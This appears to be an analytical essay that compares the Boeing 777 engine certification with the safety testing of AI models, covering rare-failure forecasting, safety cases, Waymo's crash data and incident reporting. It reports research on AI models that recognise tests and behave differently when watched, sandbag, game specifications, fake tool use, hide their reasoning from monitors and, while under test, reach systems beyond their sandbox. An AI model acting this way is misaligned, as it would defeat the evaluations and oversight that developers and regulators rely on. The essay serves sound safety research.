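When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A model wrote the prompts, which were meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances, and both sets came from the same source. The researchers did not test what happens when users' prompts differ from the testers'.

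Schwarzer and Niekum came closer to real use by applying the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest risk among 2,050, only eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Users had written these prompts for other models, so even this was not a forecast of a live release.

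They explain that a forecast will be too low if users send some rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. They think no method based only on common prompts can predict this, so they propose training the model to make its risk on common prompts a better guide to its worst behavior. The equivalent in aviation would be an engine whose parts show visible wear long before they fail. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simple simulated maze with traps, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

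Angell and colleagues provoke rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the change by counting each harmful answer as p/q of a failure, where p is the original model's probability of giving that answer and q is the altered model's. An answer 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and needed a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that ordinary testing takes.

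Pratt & Whitney also made faults more likely by running its engine at twice the normal vibration. Nobody could calculate how much more likely a cracked pipe became, so the run could reveal faults but not how often they would occur in service. With a language model, a tester who can see the model's internal probabilities can calculate the increase exactly and correct for it. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous in itself, even in a test.

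The choice of prompts matters for all these methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated how likely each of 12 models was to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompts.

### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It most closely resembles what the FAA accepted for the 777, where five elements had to make up for one another's weaknesses. Safety engineers used such arguments long before modern AI, and some AI safety researchers now want developers to write them.

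Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from that older tradition, think testing alone is enough only for "everyday risks". For the most critical systems, engineers want less than one failure in a billion demands, and no feasible amount of testing can show that. The rest of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works. They think such understanding is infeasible for today's AI, because developers train it on examples and can't follow its internal workings in detail.

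Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that catch its mistakes and that engineers can analyze in the usual way. This resembles the fail-safe design of earlier airplanes. The FAA also asked Boeing to prevent failures, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI developers can do this. Others argue that training, tuning and testing the AI itself can provide more assurance, and the two accept that most real systems will need some of both approaches.

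A guard can stop a failure only if it recognizes it, and recognizing it can be the harder problem. A device that stops a self-driving car from hitting other cars must first detect them, which itself takes AI. For a chatbot, someone has to define a harmful answer precisely enough for a machine to check. If an evaluation missed a rare failure, any safety case built on it would contain the same error.

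### Learning from use

Others argue that no assessment made before release can settle whether an AI system is safe. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose assessments before operation proved badly wrong.

Strigini (2025) illustrates the point with an example. Suppose engineers have a proof that a system will have a mishap once in 10 million missions, but there's a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the true rate is one in 100. The chance of a mishap on the first mission is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the proof might be wrong. Safe operation reduces the doubt about the proof. The table continues the example using Bayes' rule and adds a case in which the rate would be only one in 100,000 if the proof were wrong.

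| Missions without a mishap | Chance of a mishap on the next, if a wrong proof means 1 in 100 | The same, if a wrong proof means 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 6.8 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

A short period of use is very good at exposing a terrible system but nearly useless for exposing a mediocre one. It also carries risk. In the first case, the chance of at least one mishap in the first 100 missions is about 6%.

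*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes staged release, in which the first stage is small enough that the risk is acceptable and its safe record is used to justify a larger one. Their 2021 version applied this to self-driving cars, since nobody could show before extensive use that such cars were as safe as a good human driver. The European regulators' 120-minute limit for new 777s and United's voluntary limit were staged releases in this sense.

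A track record is weaker evidence once the system or its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven safely through one season and must now drive in the same city in another, with different rain, light and traffic. Its method lets some of the old record count if an assessor has grounds to believe the new conditions are no more dangerous. With language models, the model itself often changes, and the OpenAI study covered four releases in about seven months. The 777's upgraded oil line posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

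*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found that some people who build and use AI at work trust it mainly for its results, which the paper calls "operational trust." One respondent, whose scheduling software serves airlines, said his customers have relied for decades on calculations they can't inspect, and that about 10,000 crew members look at the results and wonder why they didn't get a better schedule. Another found AI most useful in recovering from disruptions as they happen, where people learn within seconds whether it worked, and least useful in monthly planning, where that takes weeks. If harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, a staged release may expand before anyone notices a problem.

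Monitoring after release can detect warning signs before harm occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest prompts during use to see how close a model is getting to a failure. OpenAI's second round of grading can also show that a kind of misbehavior has become more common.

### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an AI application with a long measured record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, as Strigini (2021) recounts. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same calculation applies to engine hours without a shutdown.

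RAND's total looked far off for years. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for checking such cars' decisions, compared it with the 20 million miles then claimed by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 at 271.3 million miles, which is almost exactly RAND's distance.

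But RAND's figure assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. By that account the Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that were someone else's fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone.

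Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much better. The table shows crashes per million miles. The first row comes from Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, which gives the figures per kilometer. The last row comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

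| Source and period | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, five areas, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.68 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo, Phoenix, to December 2025 | Any injury | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Any that police would probably hear about | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it estimates human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a difference too large for luck to explain.

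Waymo estimated the human figure itself, using police reports and adjusting for where its cars drive. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have almost no snow. The independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes, but it covers only 50 million miles. In Austin, it found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', so a good average can hide a city where the cars do no better.

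Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports further objections. Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic braking. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Boeing had to arrange its data collection before the 777 won approval.

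Waymo still finds faults in service after this many miles. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted before the fault caused a crash there.

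## Do the conditions that made the 777's tests informative hold for AI?

The 777's test flights totaled about 6,000 engine hours, far too few to measure the shutdown rate the FAA wanted. The FAA could still learn a lot from them because of six conditions. Boeing knew how earlier engines had failed, and it tested the airplane in roughly the way airlines would use it. An engine runs the same way whether or not a regulator is watching. Airlines then received much the same airplane that Boeing had tested. Engineers could trace a fault to a part and show that a new part fixed it, and the FAA heard about whatever went wrong afterward. None of these conditions held perfectly for the 777, and several hold much less well for AI models.

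### A record of past failures

Boeing and the FAA had a record of what had gone wrong on earlier airplanes, including causes such as frayed wires and connectors that mechanics could swap. The record also helped the FAA design the tests, since a 3,000-cycle run makes sense only if most problems appear within 3,000 cycles.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are a record of failures too, but they show when a model failed and rarely why. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who replayed old conversations with new models, tested this record as a forecasting tool. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they worked out how earlier GPT-5 models' scores on the prompts related to their actual rates of bad answers, then used that relationship to predict GPT-5.4's rates. The prompts were of some use, but replaying ordinary conversations gave a better forecast for six of the nine.

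Researchers also look for causes by comparing models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning, and varied how much some other models reasoned before answering. More reasoning went with slightly more gaming, though the size of the effect differed a lot between models. This can help a tester decide where to look, but it is only a tendency, and a developer can't remove it the way a designer can reshape a connector.

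Some failures do not appear in earlier models. Calculator hacking, the faked web search that OpenAI's simulation underestimated, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehavior over simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, and it would have found the problem before release. This is encouraging, but the result covers one fairly common behavior that they already knew existed, and they call it "limited positive evidence".

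The best reply is the FAA's answer to its critics, that a manufacturer can still learn from how it introduced other new technology. The argument suits AI fairly well, since GPT-5.2's record was about as good a guide to GPT-5.4 as the simulation was. It weakens when a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. A more powerful engine may break in new ways, but it doesn't acquire abilities that nobody designed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability."

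### Tests that resemble use

The FAA wanted Boeing's large tests to match the final airplane and the way airlines would fly it, but they didn't match completely. Some of the faults that later annoyed United were in parts of the airplane the test flights had barely used, such as the passenger doors and cargo equipment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes a similar gap between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in use. Ordinary evaluations often consist of exam questions or deliberately difficult requests, which few users send. Replaying real conversations narrows the gap. Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior in three releases and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real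 rates.

That is good by the standards of AI testing. But a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, because forecasts can be several times too high and still rank them correctly. An error of that size would matter in aviation, where the shutdown limits for 120-minute and 180-minute approval, 0.05 and 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, differ by a factor of only 2.5.

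The main study also left out large parts of real use, including business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. It replayed only the model's next reply. Preliminary attempts to simulate longer exchanges did not improve the forecasts much, which suggests that replaying a single reply loses little accuracy for chat. It may lose more for agents, which can take hundreds of steps on one task, each depending on the last.

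*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer service agents before release. In the test environment, the agent sees the same tool descriptions as in live service and chooses which tools to use, but any tool that depends on live data returns an invented response in the right format. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests. It "deliberately stops at the tool boundary", so it can't show what the agent would do to a customer's account. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers, so the simulation screens agents before a period of live service but does not replace that period.

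OpenAI went further with its own coding agents by letting the model that simulated the tools look up the record of the original session, so it could reproduce events such as a service that briefly stopped responding. Williams and colleagues thought this might be important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Boeing had a similar reason for flying diversions on one engine, since it is easy to test only normal conditions.

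Realistic tests of AI agents are also dangerous. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) has since concluded that, for now, developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means OpenAI first observes a model in conditions less like those in which people will use it. Boeing, by contrast, could fly a 777 on one engine for three hours because a trained crew had accepted the risk and the other engine was still running.

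The best reply is that an AI developer can copy the conditions of use more exactly than Boeing could. Boeing couldn't record an airline flight and repeat it with a different engine, but OpenAI can give a new model the exact messages users sent to the old one. This condition may hold better for chat than it did for the 777, though it doesn't yet for agents.

### A product that can recognize a test

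Unlike an engine, an AI model can recognize that it is being tested. The people around an engine do know about the test, though, and Boeing's mechanics may well have taken extra care with the FAA watching.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a piece of information in a long text and speculated that someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes an experimental training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

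*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute) cites a larger increase. Anthropic found that the rate at which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But a model may recognize a test without writing so, so these figures are lower limits. To measure the underlying ability, Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly.

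The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read them and answered up to five either-or questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured the model's performance. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could work badly on another. They then calculated how often a model would give a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest within their families.

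Williams and colleagues ran a related test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table gives the results for real conversations and for traditional tests.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classified the exchange as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
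| GPT-5.2's reasoning dealt with how overseers would monitor or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

An alignment test checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The first row corresponds to a score of about 0.97 on Li and colleagues' scale, well above the 0.78 to 0.83 they found for OpenAI's models. The difference probably comes from the material. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

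Suppose, as the worst case, that a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test and otherwise behaved as it would in real use. If it recognized 98.9% of tests, the low end of the range, only 11,000 of a million test prompts would show how it behaves in real use. A million prompts without a failure would normally put the highest plausible failure rate at about one in 330,000, but 11,000 would put it at about one in 3,700. If the model recognized every test, the tests would provide no evidence about real use.

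How close real models come to this worst case is in dispute. Much of the research looks at what happens when someone changes a model's awareness on purpose:

- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Their safety-related behavior changed, but by different amounts and in different directions from one model to another.
- The Apollo and OpenAI researchers inserted or removed passages about testing in a model's written reasoning, and this changed how often it acted covertly.
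- Knecht and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of change in open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents these results together, and they may conflict less than they seem to. Knecht and colleagues edited only what the models wrote, and a model's behavior may depend on recognizing that it is being tested even when it never writes that down. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Apollo and OpenAI researchers also edited the written reasoning and did find an effect. They studied different models and a different kind of behavior, and either could account for the difference in results.

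*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should treat recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it as separate things. Other work supports the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented tests and real use differently internally, regardless of what they wrote. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested, but considered it likely that they sometimes knew.

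Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because nothing it does there has consequences, though it may also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. So a tester can't simply assume that the real failure rate is a bit higher than the measured one.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a document Anthropic published that year reports that an outside organization declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. The 777 equivalent would be the Reliability Assessment Board refusing to read the teardown report because the engine had run differently on the test stand than it would in service.

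The most practical answer is to use tests that don't look like tests. In Williams and colleagues' replays of real conversations, all three measures in the table came within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. But the match may be less complete than that suggests. Li and colleagues found that a conversation carries traces of the model that took part in it, and every model they tried rated transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. When they replaced up to the last nine messages of a conversation with a new model's, the old model's traces remained, so a replay differs slightly from a conversation that the new model has had from the start.

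Researchers can also try to switch off a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles, only when it was being tested. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to write code during a test as it did in real use. This is like trying an inspection method on a part with a known crack to find out whether the method works at all. However, a habit researchers planted may be easier to remove than one a model picked up by itself, and outsiders usually have no access to a commercial model's internal activity.

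In its more modest September guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to track whether a model recognizes tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI also advises against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders used in training. Otherwise, training could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would improve the measurement without fixing the problem.

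If this condition fails, it does more damage than any of the other five, because it can undermine them. Even a large, realistic and carefully recorded test is worth little if the model behaves differently during the test than it does in use.

### A product that changes after the test

The FAA counted only test failures involving parts that matched the final 777 design, so the results applied to the airplane that airlines would get. When a commenter on the 1993 proposal asked about later variants, such as engines with more thrust, the FAA declined to specify the tests in advance. It said they would depend on how much the new design shared with the approved one and how much credit its service record deserved. This approach worked reasonably well but not perfectly. For example, a shipping cap was left in the PW4000's new oil line.

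AI products change faster, and often without getting a new name. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. During the period, OpenAI revised the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments, and users' requests also changed, so the researchers couldn't say how much each contributed.

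New tools are a bigger change. A model without a browser can't misuse one as a calculator, for example. If a developer connects a model to a customer's email, replaying old conversations can't reveal how the model would behave with the connection, because none of them contain requests that use it. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

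A safety case has the same limit, because it covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Once the context changes, someone has to check which steps of the argument still hold. Nubank's engineers found that even their simulation matched the live service only if they kept updating its tool descriptions, login arrangements and profiles.

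One good reply is that all copies of an AI model are identical. Software has no bad batches of gearbox parts or over-tightened bolts, whereas maintenance errors caused half of the 777 shutdowns the FAA reviewed. A test result for one copy therefore applies to every copy in the same setup, but so does a flaw. GE could tell airlines to make sure that no 777 had suspect gearboxes on both engines. An AI developer can't isolate a model's weakness this way, because a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat them all.

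The other reply is that an AI developer can feasibly repeat the tests after every change. The FAA didn't make GE repeat its 3,000 cycles for a higher-thrust GE90, presumably because of the time and cost. Rerunning a set of replayed conversations after revising a model's instructions would take only hours. Whether this condition holds for AI therefore depends mostly on whether developers treat a new tool or a revised instruction as a new design that needs testing.

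### Tracing and fixing a fault

The FAA wouldn't approve the 777 until Boeing had proven fixes to the design, manufacturing or procedures for every significant problem and any similar problems elsewhere in the airplane.

An engineer who finds an engine short of oil can follow the pipe to the leak. Developers of AI models usually can't trace a fault this way, but they can change the process that made the model. OpenAI's September guidelines deal with "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well in training by an unintended shortcut. OpenAI advises developers to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment and to use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data. In the FAA's terms, this is a manufacturing change. It may well reduce the problem, but nobody can identify the part that was faulty.

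Calculator hacking is an example of a known fault that persisted in a later model. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI already had a name for it and a grader to detect it by the time the company made its forecasts for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still did it 35 times per 100,000 replies in use.

Showing that a fix has worked is much easier, at least for a common fault. A developer can replay the same conversations with the old and new versions of a model and compare them. To show with 95% confidence that calculator hacking had become ten times rarer, occurring in no more than 3.5 of every 100,000 replies, the developer would need about 86,000 replies with no cases of it. OpenAI's search for new misbehavior covered about 700,000 replies. The 777's engineers couldn't repeat a flight that many times, so they had to accept much less evidence.

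Unlike a replaced oil pipe, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, so a retest can show that a fix worked only if the model behaves normally during it. When researchers at Apollo and OpenAI trained models to act covertly less often, the models' awareness of being tested also affected the results. If training makes a model better at recognizing the situations in which testers look for a fault, the fault will appear to be fixed even if it isn't.

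Tracing also depends for now on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Williams and colleagues use graders that rely on this reasoning to detect deception, and they concede that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

The strongest argument on AI's side is that the FAA didn't insist on repairing the part either. It accepted extra inspections as temporary solutions, and a crew could still shut down a bad engine and fly on the other. OpenAI similarly relies on several layers of protection, including isolated environments and monitoring, so that one can stop what another misses. These layers limit the harm from a fault whose cause nobody understands, but they don't provide the evidence the FAA asked for next, that the same fault wasn't present elsewhere.

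### Reporting faults to a regulator

Boeing had to report problems to the FAA during the 777's first years with airlines, and the FAA kept the idea in its general rule. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007) requires manufacturers that use the early route to ETOPS approval to report, track and resolve problems.

AI developers have begun to face similar duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. It covers the models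 OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

These laws have a higher threshold for harm than the FAA's tracking system, which also covered leaks and cracks that mechanics found on the ground. The FAA could keep the 777's shutdown rate low largely because it heard about the cracks. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that exceeded its instructions but did little damage might be the AI equivalent of a cracked oil line, and a regulator might never hear of it.

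OpenAI's September guidelines would help provide the evidence. They call for developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. But they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and not the model's later use by staff or customers. They are also a company's proposals, whereas the 777's special conditions were binding.

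A developer has one advantage over Boeing, which depended on airlines to report what happened to their engines. OpenAI can examine conversations on its own service, and after each release Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against them. Outsiders usually can't see the models' private reasoning. Without it, the graders' forecasts from public conversations were off by an average factor of 3.1 for misaligned behavior, compared with 2.5 with access, though this difference could be due to chance. The information is in better form than anything the FAA had in 1995, but most of it stays with the company, which has an interest in the result.

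### Tests that can be repeated, and tests that stop a release

The great advantage of AI testing is that tests can be repeated quickly. GE needed 123 days to fly its 1,000 flights in 1996. Nubank's system runs 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, so running nonstop it could complete about 1.8 million in the time GE took. Much of the difficulty in the 777's case came from having too few hours to measure a low failure rate. With 1.8 million conversations, that problem largely disappears for a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

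The problem returns for rarer faults, and repetition doesn't help with the other conditions. If the test conversations leave out a tool that customers use, running more of them won't reveal how the model handles it. If the model recognizes a test, repeating that test won't reveal how the model behaves with customers.

Tests have also stopped a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorized to do. In its November statement, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI lost time on a product it wanted to sell, which is some evidence against the reasonable suspicion that a company will always find a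 way to pass its own product. The closest parallel is the FAA board's decision to defer the GE90's ETOPS plan after an engine surged.

A failure in testing is informative even when the conditions for a good test are poor. The Federal Register review of the 737 concluded that a significant failure in testing is better evidence than the lack of one. Failures are a little harder to interpret for AI, since a model may misbehave in a test because it has recognized that nothing is at stake, but a developer would be unwise to assume that explanation.

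OpenAI will decide for itself when GPT-6.1 Astra is ready, whereas Boeing couldn't overrule the Reliability Assessment Board on the GE90, and every member of that board worked for the FAA. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.
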